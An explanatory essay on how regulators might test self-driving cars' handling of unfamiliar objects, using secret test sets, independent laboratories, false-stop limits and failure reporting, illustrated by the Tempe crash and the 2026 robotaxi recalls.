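Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of statistical testing long ago. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) criticises a paper on self-driving cars for overlooking work by Butler and Finelli, and by Littlewood and Strigini, from almost 25 years earlier.

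The tester must also count false stops, because a robot that stops for everything would pass the object test. Hoss and colleagues say UL 4600 already requires makers to report both false negative and false positive rates as evidence about perception. A road test could include harmless things such as steam, leaves and drifting plastic bags, and set a limit on how often the robot may stop for them.

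### Who would keep the test objects secret?

A robot trained on the 300 test objects might recognise them all and still have no safe response to an unfamiliar object. Keeping the test objects secret matters less for a simple laser scanner, because it does not learn from examples.

It is also hard to establish that an object is unseen. Madala and Do point out that one model in a car may not recognise something that another model, or the engineers, would. The billions of internet images used to train some models probably include mattresses. A robot that recognises a mattress and avoids it should pass, but the tester learns little about its fallback. The test should therefore include some purpose-built objects that belong to no ordinary category, such as odd shapes in unusual materials.

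The test objects would not stay secret for long, because the robot's cameras record them. Suppose a laboratory owns 3,000 objects and picks 300 at random for each test. After one test, the maker has seen a tenth of the collection, so its next test would include about 30 familiar objects. The laboratory would do better to retire each object after use. It could then publish the retired objects so that every maker could learn from them.

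Makers should not keep the test set themselves. Brooks makes a similar point about the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), in which the US regulator NHTSA gives cars safety ratings. A proposed law would let makers submit their own results, and Brooks argues that they could not be trusted to report poor ones. NHTSA also uses failures in its own NCAP tests to look for defects, so it would lose that information.

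An independent laboratory working for the regulator is probably the best choice. The UN rule on automated lane keeping is a partial precedent. Hoss and colleagues explain that the rule describes the test scenarios but lets a technical service, an outside body that checks compliance, choose and vary the details. A maker knows, for example, that its car will face a pedestrian near the edge of its sensors' view, but not exactly where.

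Secret tests would be harder to introduce in the United States, where binding vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley notes. A regulator could publish the permitted sizes, materials, speeds and passing score, and keep only the choice of objects secret, but a court might still find this too vague. NCAP may be a better place to start, because it rates cars and does not decide whether companies may sell them.

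The laboratory would have to repeat at least part of the test after major software updates. Simulation would make this cheaper, but Hoss and colleagues argue that tests with real sensors remain essential because it is hard to simulate how sensors interact with the world.

### What each form would have caught

The Tempe crash and the 2026 recalls offer a rough comparison:

| Requirement | Can an outsider check it? | Main cost | Tempe crash | 2026 recalls |
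|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed behaviour | Yes, on a track or from logs | Slowing for harmless objects | Yes, if a changing label counts as unidentified | Possibly smoke |
| Test with unseen objects | Yes, if the objects stay secret | Test sites, new objects and repeat tests | Probably, if some objects crossed the road | Smoke, if the test included it |
| Safety case claim | Only if an independent reviewer reads it | Writing and review | Perhaps | Perhaps smoke |
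| Report and repair | Partly, because makers hold the data | Somebody may get hurt first | Only if Uber had to report near misses | All, but only after incidents |

None of these would have helped in Tempe unless it also applied to prototypes on public roads.

The details of a prescribed behaviour would have mattered a great deal in that case. The car would have braked in time under a rule that also covered changing labels, but not under one that applied only while the label was "other".

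A tester could have exposed the car's faulty predictions without reading the code, by pulling an unfamiliar object across the road and checking whether the car predicted its movement. A safety case claim would have required Uber to justify treating "other" objects as static. A good reviewer would probably have rejected that assumption, but a careless one might have accepted it.

A fallback for unidentified objects would have done little to prevent the failures behind most of the 2026 recalls. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that passed ramp-closure signs. Those cars needed to recognize that the road was closed, and treating each cone as a possible moving object would not have helped them do so. The fallback also would not have helped the car that lost sight of a police officer's hand signals. It might have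 helped the Zoox car that drove into smoke, if its sensors detected the smoke.

A duty to report and repair failures can cover all of these, because it applies whatever the cause. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that evidence gathered before deployment is likely to leave too much uncertainty, so makers should use data from the road to check their expectations. But this duty does not prevent the first incident, and it works only if the company looks hard for problems and admits them. Consumer Reports wants companies to report near misses, hard braking and evasive steering as well as serious crashes. In Tempe, Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, so reports of close calls might have revealed the danger before anyone died.

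The repair also has to be broad enough. When Waymo issued its June recall, it said it had found "an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Rivers reported that its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Smith told the Senate that "one unforeseen risk points to many more foreseeable risks", and that a company should explain what it has learned more broadly (*Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, 2026). A regulator could make this a requirement, so that after a car drove into smoke, for example, its maker would have to show how the same software handles steam, dust and spray.
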